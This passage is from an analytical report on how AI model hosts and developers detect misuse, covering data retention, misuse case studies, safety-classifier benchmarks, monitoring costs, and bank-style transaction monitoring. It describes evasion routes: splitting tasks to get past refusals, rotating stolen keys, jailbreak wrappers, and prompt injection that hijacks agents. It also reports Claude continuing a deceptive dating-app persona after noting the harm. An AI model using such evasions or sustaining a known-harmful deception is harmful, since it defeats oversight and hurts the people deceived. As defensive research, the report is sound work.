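| DigitalOcean | DigitalOcean, 10 November 2026 | None; batch results about 30 days, violating batch content up to a year | Apparently for batch jobs | Not stated | Payment method in Skelton's test |
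| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, 5 December 2026 | None unless the customer opts in, a CSAM check flags the content, or the request goes to a Safety Retention host | CSAM check; topic labels for a small sample | Flagged CSAM | Not stated |
| abliteration.ai | *Data Handling at abliteration.ai*, 22 January 2026 | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The evidence for the last column is the weakest. Skelton described his experience of signing up rather than each host's full rules, but he reported no request for a passport or proof of a company's existence. Police could start from the name on a payment card, unless the card was stolen. For a Together AI customer, they might have to get that name from the payment processor, because Together AI keeps only confirmation that the customer has paid.

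All these hosts keep some metadata, even those that keep no text. OpenRouter will not delete a customer's activity logs on request. Metadata could let any of these hosts spot a stolen API key by a sudden jump in traffic, but not a fraudster who asks a model to write a single letter.

### Who asks for monitoring?

Anthropic can require monitoring because no host can run Fable without its permission. AWS calls Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", meaning that it belongs to a class of models with extra retention, safety-review and access policies wherever they are offered. Amazon, Google and DigitalOcean are competitors, but all three require 30 days' data retention for Fable. Customers can't avoid the rule by moving from Amazon to Google, so neither host loses business to the other by enforcing it.

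Anthropic risks losing customers if it requires data retention, because they can choose another developer's model. According to Axios, the company wrote in August 2026 that required retention would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it intended to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. It said customers had asked for predictability about how it would protect their content.

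Hosts of open-weight models face the same pressure more strongly, because their rivals sell the identical model. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to hosts that store nothing. If a host of DeepSeek's models began keeping prompts for 30 days to catch fraud, OpenRouter could send the restricted traffic to another host of the same model, and the customer might never notice. The first host would lose revenue without gaining anything it could bill for.

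OpenRouter's Safety Retention category partly reduces this penalty. OpenRouter still sends requests from self-service customers who ask for zero retention to hosts in that category unless the customers opt out, but it excludes those hosts by default for enterprise customers. A host that kept prompts only to prevent abuse might therefore keep much of its traffic from small customers but lose large companies, which are probably more valuable accounts and less likely to commit crimes.

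Disk space is too cheap to explain why hosts store so little. The average request from an agent on OpenRouter has 86,200 tokens, or about 345 kilobytes at four characters per token, so a million of them would fill 345 gigabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the host would pay about $7 to keep them for 30 days, against roughly $10,000 in revenue. Privacy seems to be worth more to customers than that $7. OpenRouter offers a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts to improve its product, which would come to $100 on the same million requests. It does not publish how many accept.

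A developer could in theory use an open-weight model's licence to require hosts to monitor for misuse. It would then have to find out whether hosts around the world were complying, without being able to see their systems, and sue those that weren't. With Fable, Anthropic can stop supplying the model instead of going to court.

Microsoft's treatment of gpt-oss shows that a host can monitor open-weight models without losing its market. Microsoft sells those models alongside OpenAI's closed ones and may find one set of rules simpler than two. Its customers also buy many other services from it and are less likely than OpenRouter's to switch hosts over a single policy. Mistral, a French developer that publishes open-weight models and hosts its own, requires customers to request zero retention. According to Mistral's *Zero data retention*, they must give a legitimate reason, and the company may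 refuse. Someone who wants to leave no record must at least explain why to a person first, though Mistral does not say how thoroughly it checks the explanation.

### Where practice may differ from policy

Some of the written rules are incomplete. Microsoft used to state that it stored all prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that this statement had disappeared from the privacy page and asked whether the rule still applied. The current version describes storage for human review but does not specify a retention period. OpenRouter planned to start checking all requests for CSAM on 27 October 2026, but on 5 December its documentation still described the check as upcoming.

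Fireworks and Together do not say whether they screen customers' prompts. They may run no classifiers, or they may run them without saying so to avoid helping people evade them. Either host could do this while promising not to store prompts, and might still keep a classifier's output for each request. OpenAI treats classifier outputs as metadata derived from customers' content and includes them in the abuse logs that it keeps by default for up to 30 days. Together lists token counts, model names and times as examples of the metadata it retains. It does not list classifier outputs, but the list may not be complete.

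Customers also cannot easily check a host's promise about storage. Skelton uploaded a document containing a distinctive phrase, asked each host's model questions about it, deleted it, and tested whether it still influenced the answers. But he kept the searchable copy on his own computer and sent the hosts only the relevant passages. His test could therefore show whether his own application still used the document, but not whether a host had saved the passages, because saving them would not have changed the answers.

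Screening would be easier to test from outside. A researcher could open accounts at twenty hosts, send each the same series of plainly malicious prompts, and record which accounts the hosts blocked, questioned or closed. The prompts would breach most acceptable-use policies, so the researcher would need the hosts' permission, and a host that knew about the test might watch more carefully than usual. Even so, the results would be better evidence of deterrence than a privacy policy, since a criminal choosing a host cares mainly about whether it will cut him off or report him.

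## How Anthropic and OpenAI find misuse of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI keep text from many users of their closed models, pay people to study it, and publish accounts of some of the people they catch. These accounts are useful because a commercial host's privacy policy cannot show how much misuse the host would find if it did the same. The fullest account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from network break-ins to weapons design. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show its investigators' best work.

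### Data thieves with stolen keys

Anthropic banned several groups of users whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. The users had Claude map the networks they broke into and write and run programs to copy the data out. They took about 200 customers' data from one software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of an airline's passenger records.

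Anthropic does not disclose what first drew its attention, perhaps to avoid helping others hide. It says more about how it connected the users, who had their own tools and seemed unrelated. They followed the same steps from harvesting passwords to extortion, and some were careless. One, known as frkoo, exposed a server's address and several access tokens for Telegram bots. The group also stole AI keys from its victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations and keep working on frkoo's online shop for stolen payment cards. Account records would have led only to the key's owner, as with LameHug's tokens, but the card shop was a clue to who was using it.

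The investigators must have read much of what the group typed, because they report details that metadata would not reveal. For example, they report that one attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies the same attacker was extorting.

Anthropic does not say how long the whole campaign lasted. Three weeks on one key is a long time for people who went from first access to bulk theft at one company within hours. A French-speaking political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacker rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners, avoiding the sudden jump in traffic that can expose a stolen key.

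Anthropic seems to move quickly once it has noticed an attack. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. MITRE records that these attackers had split their work against about 30 organisations into separate tasks to get past Claude's safeguards. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic contacted governments, other companies and victims, and published network addresses the attackers had used.

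### Dating apps with invented members

A fraud that Anthropic studied in April 2026 left much less evidence in any one conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude generated the messages for about three-quarters of the profiles, and users paid to keep talking. The other profiles belonged to paid workers, who made video calls to reassure users. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and 2.36 million messages.

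The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no exchange showed the charges or the deception. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character in its reply. A classifier that assessed each exchange separately would have had little to judge except flirtation.

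The studio's developer documentation revealed far more. It described a control that activated only while an app store was reviewing an app, and payment pages that the studio could hide during the review. Anthropic presumably had this material because the studio also used Claude to build the apps.

The studio spread its traffic over many throwaway accounts, most of them from Chinese reseller networks, but its employees also held accounts directly. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts on such networks, so it may have first noticed the studio for reasons unrelated to romance. It doesn't say when the operation began or when the ban took place. Anthropic shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The provider of one of those models, which edited profile pictures, would have had even less reason than Anthropic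 to be suspicious.

### Ordinary requests and incriminating paperwork

Other offenders also sent requests that looked innocent on their own. A procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, then had more success after splitting the work into small web-development tasks.

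OpenAI's investigators also learn a lot when people running scams and influence campaigns use ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot using OpenAI's models posed as a flirtatious receptionist while staff used ChatGPT to run the business. Staff had it write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end. Some asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) likewise draws on work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to polish. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in October, Russian operators exposed another campaign by using ChatGPT to update their bosses.

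A host of open-weight models might never receive this paperwork. If the Cambodian scammers had used a host's model only for the receptionist and written their reports elsewhere, the host would have seen only the flirting. Requests from software agents partly fill this gap because they often include project files, but a finished chatbot doesn't need to send any.

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarised conversations, grouped similar summaries and labelled each group, so that analysts could look for suspicious groups without reading every conversation. Anthropic said Clio had helped expose a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. In 2025 the company added a method to monitor agents that operate a computer, which summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. Its 2026 report does not mention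 Clio, but describes automated detectors based on the "behavioral signature" of operations that investigators have already uncovered. These detectors are probably better at catching a returning offender than a new one. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a similar aim to Clio's.

### What could a host buy, share or do without?

These investigations depended on stored content, specialist staff, links between accounts and, in some cases, tips from outsiders.

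Stored content is the hardest source of evidence to replace. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A host that stores no content cannot run such a search. Anthropic also found a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude through a zero-retention service, so Anthropic could not see the content of their requests. The company concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention. It has an interest in that conclusion because it already imposes retention on reluctant customers, but the virology case supports it.

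Some monitoring tasks don't require the full text. A host could have linked the dating studio's throwaway accounts by fingerprinting their shared instructions, and Hugging Face could have done the same with LameHug's prompts. Fingerprints would work less well for tracing where a model's output ends up. OpenAI often confirms an influence operation by finding ChatGPT's text on social media, but in one campaign someone had removed the em-dashes from the published article, which is enough to prevent an exact match.

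If its terms allowed, a host could also start storing an account's traffic only after a tip or a pattern in the metadata raised suspicion. It would miss the earlier evidence, but it would soon collect more from a fraud that sends two messages a second.

Specialist staff are easier to get. If five investigators cost $250,000 each a year, the team would cost $1.25 million. That is about 0.1% of the $1 billion in annual revenue that Fireworks and Together have each passed, but a quarter of the revenue of a host that takes in $5 million. The smaller host could hire outside investigators for serious cases. It could also skip much of the work described in the developers' reports, because it can close an account without establishing, for example, which Russian intelligence service is behind a radio station.

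Accounts are linked through payment details, network addresses, shared prompts and similar habits. A host already has most of this information about its customers. The links matter because banning single accounts achieves little. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

A host would, however, lack one clue that helps Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies refuse service to China and Russia, so offenders there have to use VPNs, false identities or resellers, which are themselves suspicious. Anthropic's biological classifier let through most of the work of two toxin researchers, but the company then banned them for evading its regional rules. At a host that accepted Chinese customers, the dating studio could have opened one account in its own name and looked like the maker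 of any other companion app.

Anthropic and OpenAI find some misuse through outside tips, which cost them nothing to receive. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report came to light through tips from OpenAI and from an investigative group that studies the Russian mercenary company Wagner. A tip from Meta started one of OpenAI's investigations. But when a model is open-weight, it is harder to know whom to tip off. If Meta finds suspicious posts that DeepSeek's model seems to have written, it cannot tell which of OpenRouter's 131 providers served the requests, or whether the author ran the model on a private machine. Meta would have to send the posts to all 131 providers, and any that had kept no records could not check them.

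Hosts can also use what the developers publish. Anthropic listed a network address that carried the dating studio's traffic, and any host that logs its customers' network addresses could search for it in a few minutes, though the studio may have changed the address since.

### How much do the developers miss?

Neither company publishes the figures needed to calculate recall. Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic would report the same thing if it had failed to detect such activity. The case studies also give no false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how many honest customers the companies investigated or banned.

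The reports describe some failures. In one of three linked surveillance operations in China, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. The radio operation in the Central African Republic was producing propaganda every day when the investigative group sent its tip. Detection can also come too late to prevent the damage. The dating studio had already reached 25,000 people, and the data thieves had taken more than a terabyte from one company.

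Tips from outsiders could give a rough estimate of recall if the companies disclosed how many were about users they had already caught. If outsiders reported fifty operations on Claude in a year and Anthropic had already found thirty of them, its recall would be about 60% for operations that outsiders can notice. Anthropic discloses which investigations began with a tip but not how many tips were about users it had already caught, so outsiders can't calculate this.

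### Did banned users move to open-weight models?

The closest case in OpenAI's reports followed a refusal rather than a ban. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described teams that had tried the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this and does not establish which model, if any, helped with the Takaichi plan. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions users who had asked about automating their work with DeepSeek, but they asked before OpenAI banned them.

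People who misuse AI models still use closed ones even though open-weight models are available. The two Chinese influence operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although they could have run a Chinese model without hiding. OpenAI does not know why, but the operators may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and they may not have expected to be caught.

Anthropic's cases include offenders who used Claude alongside other models. The developer of the virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days of a ban, then routed prompts that Claude would reject to more permissive models. Anthropic does not say whether those models were open-weight. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but did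 not stop the system from working.

None of these accounts documents a user who turned to an open-weight model because of a ban. But Anthropic and OpenAI would rarely learn of such a move, because the user's prompts would no longer reach them.

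## How well safety classifiers separate misuse from legitimate work

A host without investigators like Anthropic's can still download a safety classifier for free and run it on every request. Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba publish classifiers as open-weight models. How well one works depends heavily on what customers send. In one test published in 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300 simple, harmless prompts, but in another it wrongly flagged 14 of 40 routine biology tasks.

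### Disguised threats and ordinary biology

The biology test appeared in August 2026 in LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six freely available classifiers on 33 disguised threats, such as pathogen genomes altered to hide their identity, and 40 routine research tasks. It pasted each task's data file, for example a genetic sequence, into the prompt. It ran each classifier three times on every task and took the majority verdict.

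Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 25 of the 33 threats, more than any other classifier, but it also flagged 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. It classified 43 of the 73 correctly, three more than a program that approved everything would have. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 8 threats and 11 legitimate tasks, a slightly higher rate for legitimate tasks. Mistral's Shieldstral returns a score instead of a verdict, and the user sets the cutoff for a flag. No cutoff would have made it useful here, because its average score was higher for legitimate tasks (0.072) than for threats (0.005).

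The classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming names. Five of the six flagged a project to control malaria with a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. Four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats. It flagged the real threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria project "Sexual Content", which would not have helped a reviewer decide what to check.

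Gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so its mistakes are easier to trace. It classified one disguised construct as ordinary crop improvement without analysing the sequence. It correctly labelled the malaria project as defensive but still flagged it because the request was for a specific design. This was partly due to LatchBio's instructions, which exempted defensive work only if it gave no meaningful help towards a weapon. A host would have to set a similar rule for every field in which its customers work.

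The sample is small, so Llama Guard 4's true detection rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. A classifier that could not tell threats from research at all would produce a gap as large as the one between 76% and 55% more than one time in twenty. LatchBio also chose threats that were hard to recognise, and most of the classifiers were not built for them. Only Llama Guard 4's list of harms explicitly mentions biological weapons. Gpt-oss-safeguard had no additional biological training data, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Another classifier, WildGuard, sometimes repeated itself on long sequences instead of giving a verdict. The results are a fair warning to a host with biotechnology customers, but poor evidence of how the same classifiers would handle a request for a phishing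 email.

### Where classifiers do better

The best classifiers are very good at judging plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated classifiers and general models instructed to act as classifiers. Its prompt test used 100 examples from each of 11 categories of harm and 300 harmless prompts, and left out borderline cases. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. The general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones.

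A perfect score on 300 harmless prompts does not show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is low enough for a large commercial host. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300. A host with millions of requests a day needs a rate below one in a thousand, and showing that with similar confidence would take about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

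Performance also fell when Waibl and colleagues wrapped requests in jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording or format meant to get past a model's safeguards. They wrapped some harmless requests in the same way to test whether the systems could distinguish a request's purpose from its form. The median dedicated detector flagged about half of these harmless requests, and the median general model flagged 14%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. A host might reasonably want to know when a customer disguises a harmless request as an attack, but it should not count the request as misuse.

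Responses are easier to judge than requests, at least for one new classifier. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers with each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The paper's own classifier, which the AI company Reflection released in November, caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. The best competitors caught about 66% of each. Reflection wrote both the test and the policy, which probably favoured its product. Still, a host can check the responses it generates, and a response may reveal a purpose that the request concealed.

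The Iris classifier was weaker on some of the requests that matter most, catching 61.1% of those about chemical weapons and 76.3% of those about cyberattacks. Reflection intends it for English conversations and has not yet extended it to agents, which send most of the tokens on OpenRouter. The labels in its training data are also debatable, since the AI judges that assigned them agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

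Classifiers can also score well on standard tests by catching harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set four text classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chats. They caught most plainly worded harmful requests but did much worse on the requests that the protected model was willing to answer. Karne concludes that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing, which is true if the aim is to stop one harmful answer. But five refused requests for ransomware are useful evidence for a host deciding whether to keep a customer. An ordinary classifier would also give more protection to a host that sells a stripped model than to most hosts, because a stripped model answers plainly worded harmful requests too.

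### Following an agent through a whole task

Software agents give a monitor more evidence, but the monitor has to connect it. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. In 582 of the transcripts, a user split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each looked innocent. In others, the user was the victim because instructions hidden in an email or web page hijacked the agent.

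With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split-up attacks, while one given the whole conversation up to that point caught 96%. Both used the same modest open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, so the improvement came from how the monitor used the transcript. Hosts could get much of this benefit without storing anything between requests, because agents usually resend their history at each step. A user who starts a new conversation for each request would remove this benefit.

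Most of the monitors also flagged many split-up attacks too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count this as a failure, since it would interrupt legitimate agents. They also made versions in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful, and monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these on most models. A host might accept some of both kinds of flag if it only planned to watch the flagged account more closely. Real sessions could be harder for monitors to judge, because one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tool results, and AI raters labeled where harm began.

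Unlike an outside monitor, a host can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. A small program called a probe can learn to recognise misuse from them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on Reflection's Beam model. When set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in other sessions, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

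The probe added little to the cost of serving the model. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor for the probe, output fell by 0.6%. The probe works with vLLM and SGLang, two programs widely used to serve open-weight models. But it reads Beam's activations, so another model would need its own probe. Fireworks mostly serves models that its customers have modified, and might have to check that the probe still works after each modification.

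### A hundred harmful requests in a million

If 100 of a million requests to a host were harmful, and Llama Guard 4 performed as it did on LatchBio's tasks, it would flag 76 of the harmful requests and about 550,000 legitimate ones. Roughly one in every 7,200 flagged requests would be harmful.

Ordinary traffic is much easier to classify than LatchBio's tasks, so 55% is far too pessimistic for most hosts. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate requests and still caught 76% of the harmful ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alerts, and about 7% of all its alerts would be correct. That combination is hard to achieve, because raising the threshold to reduce false alerts usually lets more harmful requests through. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched the Iris classifier on requests in Ovalle and colleagues' overall comparison, but it caught only 46.6% of the harmful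 ones under the 5% limit.

The table applies several error rates to the same million requests, again with one minute of review per alert at $30 an hour.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, as on LatchBio's tasks | 76% | 55% | 76 | 549,945 | 0.014% | $275,000 |
| Iris Content Guard, at its 5% limit | 78.6% | 5% | 79 | 49,995 | 0.16% | $25,000 |
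| Assumed low-error classifier | 76% | 0.1% | 76 | 1,000 | 7% | $540 |
| The same, plus an assumed second check | 68% | 0.01% | 68 | 100 | 41% | $84 |

This problem may not show up in published scores, because many test sets contain a much higher share of misuse than real traffic does. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. The lowest of these rates is still a hundred times the share in this example.

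### Checking twice

The second check in the table keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. It could be a larger model that checks only what a smaller one has flagged. Anthropic has used this arrangement to protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which uses more compute and combines a probe with a separate classifier. On real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an older one. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get detailed answers to all eight test questions.

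Anthropic's 0.05% includes any real attacks that the system caught, so the false-positive rate cannot be higher than that. This is good evidence that a narrow monitor can be strict while rarely flagging ordinary requests, even across an enormous volume of traffic. A host also worried about malware, fraud and sexual material would need to monitor for those too. If it ran ten equally good classifiers, each on a different subject, and their false alarms did not overlap, it could wrongly flag up to 0.5% of requests.

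Google studied a similar arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where a probe selects what a more expensive language model examines. OpenAI likewise uses small, fast classifiers to select what its internal Safety Reasoner examines, because running a reasoning model on everything would take too much time and computing power. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works from a written policy. Specialist hosts may not have that many confirmed cases to train on, especially if they store no prompts.

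Five of LatchBio's six classifiers flagged the malaria project, so a second classifier would probably have confirmed the first one's error. In the example, a second check that dismissed only half of the false alerts would raise precision from 7% to 12%, not 41%. Adding monitors to catch more misuse has the same problem. Karne tested pairs in which either monitor could raise an alert, holding each pair's combined false alarm rate at 1%. No pair beat the best single monitor, and in most pairs the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

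### Scoring accounts instead of requests

A host could count alerts by account and investigate only the accounts with many. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and two fraudsters send 50 harmful requests each. At 76% recall, each fraudster would trigger about 38 true alerts.

The 1,000 false alerts would fall unevenly on legitimate customers. Suppose ten security firms and biology laboratories receive 50 each, and the other 500 are scattered over 988 ordinary customers. If the host suspended accounts after one alert, it would cut off about 400 innocent customers. At the typical pace of agents on OpenRouter, 1,000 requests take less than two and a half hours, so many of these customers would lose service on their first day. If the host instead investigated only accounts with ten or more alerts, it would almost certainly examine only twelve, belonging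 to the two fraudsters and the ten security firms and laboratories. Precision would rise from 7% of alerts to 17% of investigated accounts.

The ten specialist firms would be flagged again every month unless the host kept a record of clearing them. It could verify each firm once, record its type of work, and raise the threshold for flagging that firm on that subject. That would spare the firms repeated questions and the refusals that security defenders already meet on some hosted models. It would also make their accounts more attractive to thieves, so the host would still need to watch for sudden changes in how a cleared account is used.

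Counting alerts by account misses misuse spread across many accounts. If 100 people each sent one harmful request, or one fraudster used 100 accounts that the host had not linked, no account would come near ten alerts. A router that sends all its customers' requests through one account would exceed any fixed threshold within minutes, so the host would need the router either to forward a stable identifier for each customer or to count each customer's alerts itself.

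### What review would cost a host

A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the low-error classifier's 1,076 alerts would need about 18 hours, at a cost of $540. That is about 5% of the $10,000 in revenue from a million agent requests, but nearly 40% of the revenue from a million requests from people.

One minute is probably too short to review an alert on an agent request. An average agent request would take more than four hours to read in full, so the reviewer would need software, such as a probe that scores every token, to point out the suspicious passage. If each alert took ten minutes, review would cost about $5,400 per million requests, over half the revenue.

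Some alerts would also need an expert, because a general reviewer could recognise a ransom note but not a dangerous gene in what looks like a crop-breeding project. If one alert in twenty went to a specialist for half an hour at $150 an hour, this would add about $4,000. Having people review only the classifier's least confident verdicts might save some of that money. But *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares general models and dedicated classifiers on seven benchmarks, found that human review helps some models far more than others.

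Automated review is much cheaper. If a second model costs about as much to run as the one the host sells, it can reread an agent request for roughly a cent. Rereading all 1,076 flagged requests would cost about $11, and the whole million $10,000, as much as the host earned from them. A small classifier could still screen every request. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on their own machines for $0.129 per thousand prompts, or $0.004 per thousand when they processed many at once. A host would pay more because agent requests are far longer than the prompts they tested.

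Human review is expensive but possible for a typical host. If OpenRouter's 570 million daily requests were divided equally among its 131 providers, each would handle about 4.4 million. At one minute per alert, reviewing the low-error classifier's alerts would take about ten reviewers working eight hours every day and cost about $850,000 a year. The second check would reduce this to two reviewers. Account scoring could reduce it further, though each investigation would take longer. These figures assume that the host stores flagged text long enough for someone to read it, which many specialist hosts promise not to do.

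### Amazon's million false reports

When a scan looks for very rare material, most of what it flags can be wrong, as Amazon found in 2025. Amazon searched billions of publicly available items for child sexual abuse material before using them to train its AI models. It removed all 1,098,047 items that the scan flagged and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. After later human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the reports and retracted the other 99.60% as false positives.

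Amazon does not publish the exact number of items it scanned. If it scanned two billion, for illustration, it wrongly flagged about 0.05% of them, roughly the share of exchanges that Anthropic's two-stage system flags. Only about two items in a million were then confirmed as CSAM, so even this low false-positive rate produced 250 false alarms for every correct one. Amazon says it was looking for known CSAM but does not say what caused the errors, which loose matching may explain. Amazon also says it has since improved the system and substantially reduced the false-positive rate.

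Removing a million harmless items from billions barely affects a training set, so Amazon had good reason to discard anything suspicious, but much less reason to report it all before anyone had looked. The false alarms did not close anyone's account, because no customer had uploaded the items to Amazon. A host that treated alerts about its customers' prompts the same way could cut off innocent people and report them for one of the most serious crimes. It might therefore use a low threshold to flag a prompt for a second check, a much higher one to suspend an account, and require a person to confirm the finding before reporting anyone.

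Amazon's photo-storage service, Amazon Photos, monitors customers more carefully. It compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and human reviewers verify the matches. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images across 3,069 accounts. A host could use the same method for images that customers attach to prompts. It would be much less useful for text, because most prompts are new and wouldn't be on a list of known criminal requests. A list could still catch malware that repeats a prompt word for word, as LameHug did.

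## How banks monitor transactions, and with what results

American banks have for decades run the kind of system a careful host might build. Software flags a payment, an employee reviews it, and if it still looks suspicious, the law requires the bank to report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

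### From a new account to a police database

When a person opens an account, the bank takes their name, address, date of birth and identification number, and checks them against documents or a database. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 introduced this requirement, and a 2016 rule required banks to learn more about customers, including who owns a business. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal that would change how often banks collect ownership details.

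Banks can check a passport fairly well but have more trouble finding out who is behind a company. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, called the US system mature and highly capable but listed corporate transparency among its gaps, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026).

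Next the bank rates the customer's risk from facts such as the type of business, its location and how much cash it expects to handle. A caterer who takes cash at weddings will probably get a higher rating than a teacher with a monthly salary, and the software will monitor his account more closely. A high rating is weak evidence of crime. Nineteen large banks that answered a 2018 survey had about 2.36 million "high risk" customers. At the median bank, about 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report in 2017.

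Transaction monitoring, the automated search of payments for signs of crime, begins once the account is in use. Much of it relies on simple rules. A bank must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 in a day, so a rule might raise an alert when a customer makes three deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Banks also use statistical models that compare a customer with similar businesses or with its own past activity. Some alerts come from outside the payment data, such as from a critical news story about an existing customer, an example Baer gave Congress in *Greg Baer Testimony* (2017).

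An analyst then looks at the caterer's history. If the deposits came in June and match a run of wedding bookings, she closes the alert. If they don't, she passes it to an investigator, who may ask the caterer about the money and look for links to other accounts. The bank generally has to file a report within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. In the report, the bank names the people involved and explains in prose what looked wrong.

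The money has usually moved by the time a bank files a suspicious activity report, so the report is mainly a lead for investigators. It enters a database that officials at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. The customer may keep the account for years without learning that the report exists.

### The law behind the reports

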